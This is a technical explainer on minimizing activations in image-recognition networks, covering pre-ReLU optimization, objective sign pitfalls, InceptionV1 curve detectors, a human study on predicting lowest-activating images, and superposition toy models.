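# Minimizing activations: what the negative side of a vision unit shows

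## Signed activations and images made by optimization

Feature visualization is a family of methods for finding out what the parts of an image-recognition network respond to. Usually, a researcher picks one part of a trained network, starts from an image of random noise, and changes the pixels step by step until that part responds as strongly as possible. The finished image is a clue to what the part detects. The strength of the response is a number, called the activation, which can also fall far below zero, and an optimizer can minimize it as easily as maximize it. To interpret the images made by minimizing, one needs to know what an activation is, what the network does with it, and how optimization produces an image.

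### Units, weights and ReLU

An image network consists of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights across the image, producing a grid of numbers called a channel. One number in the grid is called a neuron, though many writers also use "neuron" for the whole channel. A "unit" is either a channel or a neuron, read as a single number for an image or for a place in an image. To get one number from a channel, a researcher can average the grid or take the value at one place. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) uses the value at the centre.

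The number itself comes from a short formula:

z = w·h + b

A unit's pre-activation value is z = w·h + b, where h is the list of outputs the unit reads from the previous layer, w is its list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a constant called the bias. The dot product w·h multiplies each output by its weight and adds up the results, so z can be positive or negative. Activity in an earlier unit raises z if the weight on it is positive and lowers z if the weight is negative.

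In many networks, the next step is ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(z, 0), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a unit takes input from three earlier units through weights of 1.5, −2 and 0.5, with a bias of −1. For one image, the earlier units output 4, 0 and 2, so z = 6 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 6. For a second image, they output 4, 4 and 2, so z = 6 − 8 + 1 − 1 = −2. For a third, they output 0, 5 and 0, so z = −10 − 1 = −11. After ReLU, the three values are 6, 0 and 0. The second and third images differ by nine in z, but the unit outputs 0 for both, so later layers can't use its output to distinguish them.

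The formula is only approximate in some networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out that many units sit behind a narrow intermediate layer with its own ReLU. They multiply the weights into and out of that layer and ignore the ReLU. A reported negative weight between a unit and a curve detector one full layer back is therefore often a very good approximation.

### Directions

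A layer's outputs at one position on an image x form a vector f(x), with one entry per channel. Any vector v of the same length defines a direction in that space, and its activation on x is the dot product f(x)·v. A single neuron is the special case in which v has a 1 in one entry and zeros everywhere else. The direction −v has exactly the opposite activation, so the images at the negative end of v are the images at the positive end of −v.

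Researchers study directions because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. In the vision model InceptionV1, unit 55 of the layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic, and they suspect that the network spreads some features over many neurons so that it can represent more of them, an arrangement called superposition. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found in *Feature Visualization* that random directions often look interpretable, but less often than individual neurons do. A later approach trains a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applies this approach to the model's curve detectors, which respond to curves at particular orientations, and presents new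 directions that fill gaps between the orientations the single neurons cover.

### Climbing the gradient

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the method's first decade, trace the optimization problem to Erhan, Bengio and others, who named it activation maximization. Write a(x) for the unit's value on image x. The aim is to find the x that makes a(x) largest. The network's weights stay frozen, and only the image changes:

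1. Fill the image with random noise.
2. Run it through the network and read a(x).
3. Compute the gradient of a(x) with respect to the pixels, which gives, for every pixel and colour, how much a small change there would raise the unit's value.
4. Add a small multiple of that gradient to the image.
5. Repeat until the value passes a threshold or the steps run out.

One step is x ← x + ε ∂a/∂x, where ε is a small step size. Training a network uses the same calculus, but it keeps the images fixed and changes the weights.

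If a(x) is the unit's value after ReLU and the starting noise gives a negative z, the output is zero and small changes to the pixels leave it there, so the gradient is zero. Using the pre-activation value z avoids this, and it is the only way to push a unit below zero. For a whole channel, the objective sums or averages over the grid, which tends to produce an image tiled with the preferred pattern, while the objective for a single neuron produces one copy of it.

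For a direction the natural objective is the dot product. Its weakness is that it also grows when the response vector merely gets longer, whichever way it mostly points. Carter and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, therefore multiply the dot product by a power of the cosine similarity, which measures only the angle between two vectors:

(h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

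With n = 0 this is the plain dot product, and larger n puts more weight on the angle.

Even with a well-chosen objective, an image that strongly activates one unit may also strongly activate others. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an image optimized for a classifier's "hartebeest" output, which is likely to activate the "impala" output strongly too, because the two antelopes look alike.

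### Why the first result is noise

The procedure mostly fails when run exactly as described. The unit's value rises sharply, but the image fills with high-frequency speckle that doesn't look like anything. Nguyen and colleagues show such an image for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, which labels the image a bell pepper although no person would.

The patterns form partly because the optimization can change every pixel freely. A colour image of 227 by 227 pixels has 154,587 adjustable numbers, and the objective does not require the result to resemble a photograph. Many tiny changes, each meaningless to the eye, can add up to a large change in z. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert link the patterns to adversarial examples, which are images altered almost invisibly so that a classifier gets them wrong. They do not fully understand why the patterns form, but they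 also suspect the architecture. Many layers skip positions as they slide across the image or pool neighbouring values into one, and in the backward computation these steps create a checkerboard in the gradient.

The simplest remedy is to have the optimizer maximize a(x) − R(x), where R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural. A common choice for R(x) is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is high for speckle and low for smooth areas. Blurring the image a little at every step has a similar effect. Both methods also penalize real edges, which are high-frequency like speckle.

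Random transformation shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount before each optimization step, so the process doesn't favor patterns that excite the unit only when every pixel is exactly in place. For most of their pictures, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used 2,560 steps, with 16 pixels of padding, shifts of up to 16 pixels, scaling by at most 5 percent, rotation by at most 5 degrees, and a second shift of up to 8 pixels.

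They also adjusted the waves of different frequencies that add up to an image, instead of its pixels. They rescaled the waves to equal energy and removed the usual correlations between colours. In principle this doesn't change which images are optimal, but it changes which of many local optima the process reaches. The images were better and took less time to produce. Hamblin and colleagues use a more recent parameterization of this kind, called MACO, which adjusts the phases of the waves, meaning where their peaks fall.

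A learned prior constrains the image most strongly. Nguyen and his co-workers trained a generator network to produce realistic images from a code of 4,096 numbers, then searched over codes instead of pixels. The results have natural colours and a coherent overall shape. However, a realistic dog in the picture may come from the generator rather than from anything needed to activate the unit. All these techniques can also be used to minimize a unit's activation, where they have the same biases.

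### Photographs as the alternative

The other way to study a unit is to run many real images through the network and keep those that produce the values of interest, which are called dataset examples. Researchers commonly show the nine images with the highest values.

Photographs avoid the speckle that optimization can produce, and they show the kinds of input the unit receives in use. But a photograph contains many things at once. If a unit responds to a bird on a branch, the photograph doesn't show whether the bird or the branch caused the response, and the collection may not include an image that would settle it. In an optimized image, every change from the starting noise is there because it raised the value being optimized or because the constraints favoured it. So optimization is good for finding causes, and dataset examples are good for checking whether those causes matter on real images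 and whether other kinds of image have the same effect.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert give a case where a researcher needs both optimized images and dataset examples. The optimized image for unit 143 of the layer mixed4a shows eyes and downward curves, which suggests the top of a dog's head. They then optimized several images together, with an added term that rewards differences between them. Some of these had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds to fur texture instead. The dataset examples were consistent with this, and one of them was a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

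Another advantage of dataset examples is that researchers can sample them from any point in a unit's activation range, not only the top. Researchers disagree about whether the extremes fairly represent the rest of the range.

### InceptionV1 and CLIP

Most of the evidence on what lies at the negative end comes from two models. One, InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge, which involved sorting photographs into a thousand categories. It is tiny and obsolete by current standards, but researchers have examined its units more thoroughly than those of almost any other vision model. Its layers have a fixed order and names that recur throughout the literature. The descriptions below of layers from mixed3a on follow the appendix to *Feature Visualization*.

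| Layer, in order | What its units typically respond to |
|---|---|
| conv2d0, conv2d1 | Edges and contrasts of colour |
| conv2d2 | Lines, corners, tiny curves |
| mixed3a, mixed3b | Textures of growing complexity, still very local; curves |
| mixed4a, mixed4b | Parts of objects: dog eyes, text, billiard balls, trees |
| mixed4c, mixed4d | Wheels, dogs on leashes, animal snouts |
| mixed4e | Particular animals and objects, often several unrelated ones |
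| mixed5a | Specific things such as candles, balls or traffic lights |
| mixed5b | Mostly collages that are hard to interpret |

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in early 2021, has an image side and a text side. The two are trained to give matching outputs for a picture and its own caption, and different outputs for a picture and another picture's caption. In some of the versions OpenAI released, the image side is a ResNet, a convolutional network. In others it is a Vision Transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and lets each patch use information from all the others. The Vision Transformer versions replace ReLU with a smoother function that lets through a small part of some negative values.

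Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied CLIP's ResNet models, chiefly the mid-sized RN50-x4. Its late units are far more abstract than InceptionV1's. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". They judged 76 percent of 50 sampled neurons from the last convolutional layer interpretable, plus or minus about 12 points. They also had trouble getting feature visualization to work on the largest CLIP models, for reasons they could not identify.

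### How far is far

A raw activation such as −11 means little by itself because each unit has its own scale. Researchers therefore restate activations in one of two ways, both relative to the unit's activations over a large set of images.

The standard deviation measures how widely a unit's values spread. Dividing by it makes units comparable, but the result depends on whether values are measured from zero or from the unit's average. If a unit has an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of −6 is one standard deviation below the average, which is ordinary, but three below zero, which sounds extreme. Goh and colleagues measure from zero, while other work measures from the average.

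Percentiles show how values rank, not how far apart they are. The 99th percentile, P99, is the value that 99 percent of images fall below, and P1 is the value that only 1 percent fall below. Hamblin and colleagues use these two as cut-offs to pick out strongly exciting and strongly inhibiting regions. The distances between values can be very large. One of the CLIP neurons that Goh and colleagues describe reaches values above 30 standard deviations, which nobody would ever see if its values followed a bell curve. A unit's typical range, the values it takes on most ordinary images, can occupy a small part of its full scale, with long tails on one or both sides.

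Nearly all work in this field has focused on a unit's highest activations. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *What is Missing?* that this leaves out part of what a unit does, because the images that excite it most contain as little as possible of whatever inhibits it. Hamblin and colleagues note that ReLU discards how far below zero a unit went, so it is unclear why it matters which image gave the lowest activation.

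## Optimizing an image to push a unit down

To find out what lowers a unit, a researcher can keep almost all of the procedure for maximizing it. Hesse and colleagues write the target as

x̂ = argmin z(x)

which is the image x with the smallest pre-activation value z. The optimizer computes the same gradient as before but subtracts it, so one step becomes x ← x − ε ∂z/∂x.

Minimizing a unit's activation z is the same problem as maximizing −z, because the image with the smallest z has the largest −z. To minimize the activation along a direction v, a researcher can use the same optimizer with −v in place of v.

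Pushing a unit down requires flipping the sign of its activation z(x), but not of R(x), the penalty for unnatural images. Maximization uses z(x) − R(x), so the downward version maximizes −z(x) − R(x), which is the same as minimizing z(x) + R(x). Minimizing z(x) − R(x) would instead reward unnatural patterns such as speckle.

When an optimizer pushes a unit down, it tends to fill the image with whatever inhibits the unit, rather than leave the image empty. The unit's value is z = w·h + b, so an image that leaves all the earlier units at zero gives z = b. If the earlier units pass through ReLU, no entry of h is negative, and z can fall below b only when earlier units with negative weights are active. The example unit from the previous section had weights of 1.5, −2 and 0.5 and a bias of −1. With all three earlier units at zero, z is −1. If an image drives the second one to 10 and leaves the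 others at zero, z is −21.

Hesse and colleagues read the result as a picture of the concepts whose absence the unit encodes most strongly. A unit may have several inhibitors, and a single run will usually show only the strongest. To look for others, a researcher can optimize several images together and add the reward for differences between images from *Feature Visualization*. This reward compares tables, one per image, of how strongly each pair of channels is active in the same places, and it falls as the tables become more similar. It can also add unrelated content, such as eyes, so a second inhibitor found this way needs checking against photographs.

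The usual objective for a whole channel is its average activation over the grid, as in *Native Objectives*, part of the documentation for Lucent, a PyTorch version of the visualization library Lucid. When minimizing, very different grids can give the same average. An average of −5 can come from −5 everywhere, or from −20 in a quarter of the positions and 0 in the rest.

### Why the optimizer has to read the unit before the ReLU

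After ReLU, the lowest possible value is 0, so every image that produces 0 is a minimum. The gradient doesn't distinguish between these images because, by the chain rule, the gradient of max(z, 0) with respect to the pixels x is ∂z/∂x where z is positive and zero where z is negative.

If the starting image gives z = 6, gradient descent on the ReLU output lowers z to about 0, and then the image stops changing. The resulting image fails to activate the unit, as a great many images do. If the starting image gives z = −2, the image never changes, just as in maximization. Minimizing z itself fixes both cases, because ∂z/∂x generally isn't zero on either side of the threshold. ReLUs in earlier layers still block some paths from the pixels to z, but usually not all of them.

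Common visualization code already reads z. The TensorFlow example code for DeepDream, an early program for exaggerating the patterns a network responds to, takes its outputs from before the ReLU in the copy that solaris33 (2017) posted. The Lucid tutorial does the same, and its targets have "pre_relu" in their names.

Ranking photographs by the output after ReLU also causes trouble, because a large share may tie at zero, and the "nine lowest" are then whichever nine the sorting routine put first. Hesse and colleagues make a related criticism of a 2024 method by Oikarinen and Weng, which explains a unit over its full range of activations but uses the values after ReLU for ReLU models. A concept that suppresses the unit then looks the same as an unrelated concept.

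A researcher can minimize a direction v after ReLU if v has entries of both signs, because f(x)·v can then fall below zero even though f(x) has no negative values. For example, with f(x) = (3, 5) and v = (0.8, −0.6), the dot product is 2.4 − 3 = −0.6. Units that output zero at the start still contribute no gradient, however. A direction that consists of one neuron has no negative entries, so its dot product with f(x) cannot fall below zero.

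### A score that can lose its sign

For directions, the objective from Carter and colleagues, (h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ, can give a score with the wrong sign when the layer's response h points away from v, as it often will when a researcher works with both v and −v. For example, if h·v = −6, ‖h‖ = 10 and ‖v‖ = 1, the cosine is −0.6, so the response clearly points away from v and a sensible objective should give it a negative score.

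| Power n | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −6 |
| 1 | 36 / 10 | 3.6 |
| 2 | −216 / 100 | −2.16 |
| 3 | 1296 / 1000 | 1.296 |

When n is odd, n + 1 is even, so raising a negative dot product to that power gives a positive number. An image with h·v = −6 gets the same score as one with h·v = 6 if h has the same length in both. If the starting noise gives a slightly negative h·v, maximizing the score will make it more negative.

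An odd n causes the most trouble when the aim is to compare the two ends. Replacing v by −v then leaves the formula unchanged, so the "positive" and "negative" runs optimize the same function, and any difference between their images comes only from the starting noise. Flipping the sign of the whole objective doesn't help either, because the lowest possible score is 0, which occurs when h is at right angles to v, and that is neither end.

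An even n keeps the sign of c, so replacing v by −v flips the score. The *Feature Visualization* page in the documentation of Xplique, another visualization library, lists a default power of 2. A milder weakness of positive even powers is that the score is nearly flat when h and v are close to perpendicular, as two unrelated vectors in a large layer usually are. With ‖v‖ = 1 and cosine c, the score is ‖h‖cⁿ⁺¹, and its slope with respect to c is (n + 1)‖h‖cⁿ. For ‖h‖ = 10 and c = 0.05, the slope is 10 with n = 0 but only 0.075 with n = 2. If c is negative, the optimizer can also raise the score by making the whole response weaker.

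One fix is to multiply the dot product by max(c, 0.1)ⁿ instead of cⁿ. The multiplier is then always positive, so the score has the same sign as the dot product for every n. In the example, the score is −0.6 for n = 1 and −0.06 for n = 2. This also allows fractional powers, which would otherwise be undefined for a negative cosine. A simpler safeguard, whatever the objective, is to check that the plain dot product for the finished image has the intended sign.

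### Three ways to get a negative image

The most common way to make an image that minimizes a unit's activation is to start from noise and optimize it. *Learned Features*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, gives an example from InceptionV1, using unit 484 of layer mixed4d before the ReLU. The image that maximizes the unit's activation shows wheels, and the one that minimizes it shows something that seems to have eyes. According to the caption in an online copy of the chapter, the code comes from the negative_neurons notebook in the Lucid library, so readers can make the same kind of pair for other units.

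The pair shows that the two ends can have very different content. The negative content is still uncertain, because "seems to have eyes" is one person's description of one synthetic image. The picture might show a dog's face, or only the dark round spots that a face contains.

Real images provide a check on the optimized ones. The researcher cuts photographs into patches, runs each patch through the network, ranks the patches by z and keeps the lowest. *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows such photographs beside the optimized images, and Hesse and colleagues use low-scoring patches in their experiments. Taking each patch from a different photograph helps, since otherwise one photograph with a strong inhibitor can fill the set. A patch can still contain several things, so it doesn't isolate the cause of the low score.

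The third way starts from one photograph and edits it. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, use Stable Diffusion, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture over many small denoising steps, guided by a text description. With a deterministic version of the denoising procedure, the picture depends only on the starting noise and on the text inputs at each step. The researchers can therefore compute how each of these affects a unit in a separate classifier, and adjust them instead of adjusting pixels. For an edit, they proceed as follows:

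1. Find the starting noise and text inputs that make the generator reproduce the photograph closely.
2. Use a segmentation model to mark which pixels belong to the main object.
3. Change the noise and text inputs so that the chosen unit rises or falls, with a penalty for any change to the main object.

The penalty leaves the background free to change because earlier researchers had labelled the units of interest "spurious", meaning that they respond to something that often appears with a class but isn't part of it. One was a unit of a ResNet50 classifier linked to the class "fiddler crab". Raising its activation made the sand around the crab more prominent, and lowering it removed the sand. Dry grass changed in the same way for a unit linked to "prairie chicken". The object barely changed, but the classifier's confidence in the class changed greatly with the unit's activation.

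This is good evidence about what excites those units. Each edited picture has nearly the same object as the original, so the crab can't explain the difference. It is much weaker evidence about what inhibits them. Augustin and colleagues took their units from the layer just before the final classification step, which in a standard ResNet50 holds averages of values after ReLU, so none can fall below zero. Lowering the sand unit removes the sand that was exciting it, and then there is little or nothing left to lower. Finding an inhibitor with this method would require lowering the value before the ReLU and continuing past zero.

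The generator also affects the result, because Stable Diffusion fills the space where the sand was with material that looks natural there. This matters less for a removal, since the claim is about what disappeared. It would matter more in an image synthesized to push a unit far below zero, because the new material would be the finding.

### Sharper images from newer methods

Augustin and colleagues compared their edits with an older technique, the feature attack, which also starts from a photograph and changes it to maximize a unit. The feature attack reached higher activations, but its images showed mostly artificial patterns and usually lowered the classifier's confidence in the linked class. So a more extreme activation doesn't make an image more informative.

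*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimizes an image to match the distribution of activations in reference images, instead of maximizing the unit's activation. For a unit inside the network, the reference images are the training patches with the highest average activation, each from a different photograph. The method runs them through the network and records how the values in each channel of a few earlier layers are distributed. It then adjusts a new image until its own values have a similar distribution. To compare two distributions, it sorts both lists of values and measures the difference between entries of the same rank.

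This discourages the repeated patterns that fill many optimized images. An image with forty copies of a dog's ear has far more high values in the "ear" channel than any real photograph, so it matches the references poorly. But references also share incidental content. For example, most references for a unit that detects a bird's beak may contain grass. Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each earlier value by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit under study, so the grass has little effect.

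They tested the method on five ImageNet classifiers, including two Vision Transformers. They report that its images were more understandable than those from MACO and other methods, both in measurements and in a study with human participants. All the methods still had trouble with complex spatial arrangements. Generating an image of a class takes about 40 seconds, compared with 23 to 28 for MACO, and an image for an inner unit takes two to three minutes.

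No one seems to have published a downward version. Changing the sign would not be enough, because the objective contains no activation term. A researcher would have to replace the references with the patches that have the lowest z, and weight the earlier values by how much they lowered the unit. The output would probably be easier to recognize than an image made by plain minimization, but it would depend more on the photographs, since it would copy their statistics. If all the lowest patches shared some irrelevant feature, only the relevance weights could keep it out of the image.

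### When the network passes negative values on

The discussion so far assumes that a ReLU follows the unit. Other nonlinearities pass on some or all of the negative range, which changes what a minimized image means for the rest of the network.

Leaky ReLU leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant, often 0.01. GELU, common in transformers, multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Tanh maps every value to between −1 and 1. The table gives their outputs for four values of z.

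| z | ReLU | Leaky ReLU (0.01) | GELU | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.75 | 0 | −0.0075 | −0.17 | −0.64 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.96 |
| −11 | 0 | −0.11 | about 0 | −1.00 |

With leaky ReLU, activations of −2 and −11 still give later layers different inputs, but the difference has little effect unless those layers have large weights. An image that makes such a unit strongly negative shows something the network can use, and the lower the activation, the stronger the signal.

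GELU's lowest output is about −0.17, at z ≈ −0.75, and below that the output climbs back towards zero. Images with a mildly negative z therefore give the most negative output, while those with a very negative z give almost none. Minimizing the output after GELU leads to images with z near −0.75, and an optimizer that starts at z = −3 would raise z to get there. Reaching the unit's negative end requires minimizing z, as with ReLU, and the resulting image can be read in much the same way, as something that shuts the unit off. CLIP's Vision Transformers use a fast approximation of GELU, so the same applies to the neurons inside their layers.

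A tanh unit can pass −1 to later layers as easily as 1, and which end is called positive is arbitrary. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the sign of the unit's bias and of all the weights into and out of it leaves the network's output unchanged, but the image that minimized the unit now maximizes it. Showing only the maximizing image therefore leaves out half of what the unit signals. The optimization should still target z rather than tanh(z), because tanh is almost flat far from zero.

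Some directions have no nonlinearity after them. A transformer keeps a running sum of its layers' outputs, and later layers multiply that sum by positive and negative weights. Negative values along a direction in the sum reach those layers just as positive ones do, so both ends of the direction can matter, as with tanh.

### Numbers to publish with the image

A minimized image on its own doesn't show how low the unit went. The first number to give is therefore the value of z that the finished image reached, measured without the random shifts and rotations used during optimization. The second is its distance beyond the lowest natural image:

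(z_min − z_opt) / σ

where z_min is the lowest value among the photographs, z_opt is the value of the optimized image and σ is the unit's standard deviation over the photographs. If the lowest photograph gives −11, the optimized image gives −31 and σ is 2, the optimized image lies 10 standard deviations beyond anything in the collection. A reader should then be slow to treat it as a guide to how the unit behaves on photographs.

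The lowest activation among 50,000 photographs will usually be lower than the lowest among 1,000, so the report should give the size of the collection. The activation should be measured the same way for the photographs and the optimized image, whether at the centre of the grid or as an average over it. The number of optimization steps should also be reported, because *Feature Visualization* found that the value kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially. Lucid's tutorial prints the value after 512 steps, while most images in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560, so the values from two such runs aren't directly comparable.

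The formula sometimes gives a negative number, meaning that some photograph lowered the unit's activation further than the optimized image did. The usual causes are a penalty or prior that is too strong, too few steps, or an optimizer stuck in a poor local minimum. The optimized image then doesn't show the unit's negative end, however clear it looks, and the photographs with the lowest activations are better evidence.

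## When the two ends of a unit are opposites: InceptionV1

Unit 484 of mixed4d has wheels at its positive end and something like eyes at its negative end, and no one would guess the eyes from the wheels. For some other units in InceptionV1, you can predict the image with the lowest activation from the one with the highest by reversing its colours or turning a shape around. The difference depends largely on whether a unit's inputs can be negative.

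### Pixels can be negative

A unit in conv2d0, the first layer, reads pixels directly. The code that prepares an image subtracts a constant near the middle of the pixel range, so dark pixels become negative and bright ones positive. If x is a patch of such pixels, then −x is the same patch with every value reversed, and the unit's values for the two are

z(x) = b + w·x

z(−x) = b − w·x

The unit's values for a patch x and its negative −x lie equally far above and below the bias b. If x has the highest value among all patches of the same length ‖x‖, then −x has the lowest, because the negative of any patch with a lower value would have a higher value than x. The patch with the highest value is a scaled copy of the weights, and the one with the lowest is the same copy with the signs flipped.

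Hamblin and colleagues show the effect in photographs from ImageNet's validation set. In conv2d0, the patches with the lowest activations look roughly like those with the highest, but with the colours reversed, so that orange above black in one becomes black above orange in the other.

The exact reverse of orange above black is blue above white. If a unit's weights on each colour channel add up to zero, adding one colour to every pixel leaves z unchanged, so blue above white gives the same z as black above orange. If the top colour is p and the bottom colour is q, the reversed patch has −p above −q, and adding p + q to every pixel turns it into q above p, the original with its colours swapped. Photographs of orange and black things will show black above orange more often than blue above white.

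### Outputs of ReLU cannot

From the next layer on, a unit's inputs have passed through ReLU, so every entry of h is zero or more. If an image produces a nonzero h, no image can produce −h, so the argument from reversal fails.

The example unit with weights 1.5, −2 and 0.5 and a bias of −1 shows what happens instead. Fix the length of its input list at 10, and find the highest and lowest values with and without negative inputs:

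| Inputs allowed | Inputs at the highest value | Highest z | Inputs at the lowest value | Lowest z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative | (5.9, −7.8, 2.0) | 24.5 | (−5.9, 7.8, −2.0) | −26.5 |
| Zero or more | (9.5, 0, 3.2) | 14.8 | (0, 10, 0) | −21 |

In the first row, all three inputs are active at both ends, with their signs switched. In the second row, the inputs with positive weights are active only at the highest value, and the input with a negative weight is active only at the lowest. As vectors, the two input lists point in opposite directions in the first row and are at right angles in the second.

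In later layers, whether the two ends look like opposites depends on how the inputs with positive weights relate to those with negative weights. If the inputs with positive weights respond to fur and ears and the input with a negative weight responds to car windows, the image that activates the unit most will show a furry ear and the image that activates it least will show a car window. If the input with a positive weight responds to light above dark and the one with a negative weight responds to dark above light, the two images will look much like mirror images.

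A later unit can recover an exact mirror if earlier units come in matched pairs. Let u be some signed quantity, such as the brightness at the top of a patch minus the brightness at the bottom, and let two earlier units output max(u, 0) and max(−u, 0). A later unit with weights a and −a on them computes

a·max(u, 0) − a·max(−u, 0) = a·u

which is signed again. With weights a and a, it computes a·|u| instead. A patch and its reversal then give the same value, so they end up at the same end of the unit.

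Training does produce such pairs. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a network with six hidden ReLU neurons to output the absolute values of three numbers. For each number, the network learned one neuron that responds to positive values and one that responds to negative values, and it added their outputs.

This describes what is possible given the weights. In real images the inputs don't vary independently, because a patch that excites one unit usually excites others that respond to similar things. The two ends of a real unit may therefore share some active inputs, and they only tend towards the pattern in the second row.

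### Curves that bend the other way

The clearest opposites beyond the first few layers come from the curve detectors in mixed3b. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studies ten of these neurons, unit 379 most closely. Each responds most strongly to curves at one orientation, largely regardless of their colour, brightness or texture, and its response falls off in a bell shape as the curve rotates away from that orientation. As one neuron's response fades, another's rises, so together the ten cover most of the full circle of orientations.

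Unit 379 gives values near zero for straight lines, patches without arcs and some curves about 45 degrees away from its best orientation. Its most negative values come from curves more than 45 degrees away. Hamblin and colleagues found the same pattern at the unit's extremes, where exciting and inhibiting curves had opposing orientations. The patches that neither excited nor inhibited the unit were areas of plain colour.

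This is a meaningful pair, since both ends involve curves and the value depends on which way the curve faces. But the ends are opposites in a looser sense than in conv2d0. When Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, he labelled a curve "opposing" if its orientation differed by more than 45 degrees in either direction, which covers 270 of the 360 degrees. The label therefore applies to a curve turned by 90 degrees as well as to one turned by 180, the natural mirror image.

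The derivation explains the pair even though the two ends use different inputs. The previous layer, mixed3a, already contains curve detectors at various orientations. A unit with positive weights on the detectors near its own orientation and negative weights on those at other orientations will have curves at both ends. The detectors at one end are rotated versions of those at the other, so the images are too.

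The opposition also isn't present in the earlier layers. The curve detectors in conv2d2 and mixed3a respond to a band of orientations around their best one. They also respond, more weakly, to a second band 180 degrees away, and Cammarata and colleagues call this second response an echo. The echoes are gone by mixed3b. Negative weights from detectors of the opposing curve would be one way to remove them, and weights large enough to do so reliably would often push z well below zero.

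Information about an opposing curve reaches the rest of the network without unit 379's negative values, because that curve excites another of the ten neurons. The ten neurons cover orientation the way the paired neurons in the absolute-value network cover sign. One neuron's negative end is roughly another's positive end, and each neuron passes on only its positive part.

### Can people guess the lowest image from the highest?

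In mixed5a, a late layer, the photographs with the highest and lowest activations seemed arbitrarily paired to Hamblin and colleagues, both for single units and for directions. Other people might see a connection they had missed, so the researchers ran an experiment with 48 people recruited through the Prolific website.

They used 15 directions from each of three layers, conv2d0, mixed4a and mixed5a. For each layer, they recorded the response vector at one random position for every ImageNet validation image. They grouped these vectors by angle into 1,000 clusters with k-means and picked 15 cluster centres at random. Earlier work had found such directions especially easy for people to interpret. A photograph's activation was the dot product of its response vector and the direction, taken before the ReLU and multiplied by the squared cosine of the angle between them.

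Each trial concerned one direction and went as follows:

1. The participant saw six example crops, which had the second- to seventh-highest activations.
2. Beside them were nine other crops: the one with the highest activation, the one with the lowest, and seven distractors.
3. The participant chose the crop that "the neuron would like the MOST".
4. From the same nine, the participant chose the crop at the opposite extreme. It couldn't be the crop already chosen.
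5. The program showed the correct answers.

Each participant did all 15 trials for one layer before starting the next. The distractors had activations within two standard deviations of the average for that direction. They also had to excite the layer as a whole strongly, at around the 90th percentile, so that participants couldn't find the two targets just by ruling out blurry backgrounds and awkward crops. Someone guessing at random would pick the highest crop correctly one time in nine and, after getting that right, the lowest one time in eight.

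Participants identified the highest crop well in all three layers. They identified the lowest crop significantly more often in conv2d0 than in mixed4a or mixed5a (p ≈ 0.00001).

The result fits the derivation, because a pre-ReLU direction in conv2d0 is a weighted sum of units that are weighted sums of pixels, so it has mirrored ends like a single unit. A participant who noticed the colour reversal in one trial could apply it to the next 14. In the later layers, there was apparently no such rule to learn from the feedback.

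There are two reasons not to generalize the result further. The experiment skipped mixed3b, where the curve detectors are, so it can't show at what depth opposites stop being guessable. The choice of directions may also have made the task harder. Many of the layer's responses gather around a cluster centre, but there is no reason for responses to gather at the opposite point, so the lowest-scoring crop for such a direction could be whatever happened to lie furthest away. Other directions in mixed5a might have better-matched ends, and a test limited to cluster centres would miss them.

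A unit's lowest image can be meaningful even if people can't guess it from the highest images. It might show a rival class that the network has to tell apart from the unit's own, and nobody could deduce that class from the highest images alone.

### Two features on one line

Unrelated pairs can also come from superposition. The networks that Elhage and colleagues used to study it compress a list of features x into a shorter list of numbers h, then try to recover the original:

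h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

In the training data, each feature is 0 with probability S and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The smallest case has two features and only one number to store them in. The network can store one feature exactly and drop the other, or it can use W = [1, −1], which stores the difference h = x₁ − x₂. With no bias, it reconstructs the first feature as max(h, 0) and the second as max(−h, 0).

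| x₁ | x₂ | h | Recovered x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 and 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 and 0 |

The scheme works perfectly unless both features are present, and then it loses most of the information. If S is 0.99, about one input in 50 contains at least one of the features, and one in 10,000 contains both. Storing both features is usually worth the occasional error when they are this rare, but when they are common, training keeps the more important one and drops the other. Elhage and colleagues found that the switch between these two solutions is abrupt.

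Opposite pairs also appeared in larger networks. When a network had 400 features and 30 dimensions to store them in, the features formed such pairs, two to a dimension, over a wide range of sparsity. At other levels of sparsity they formed triangles, pentagons and other shapes in which no feature has an exact opposite.

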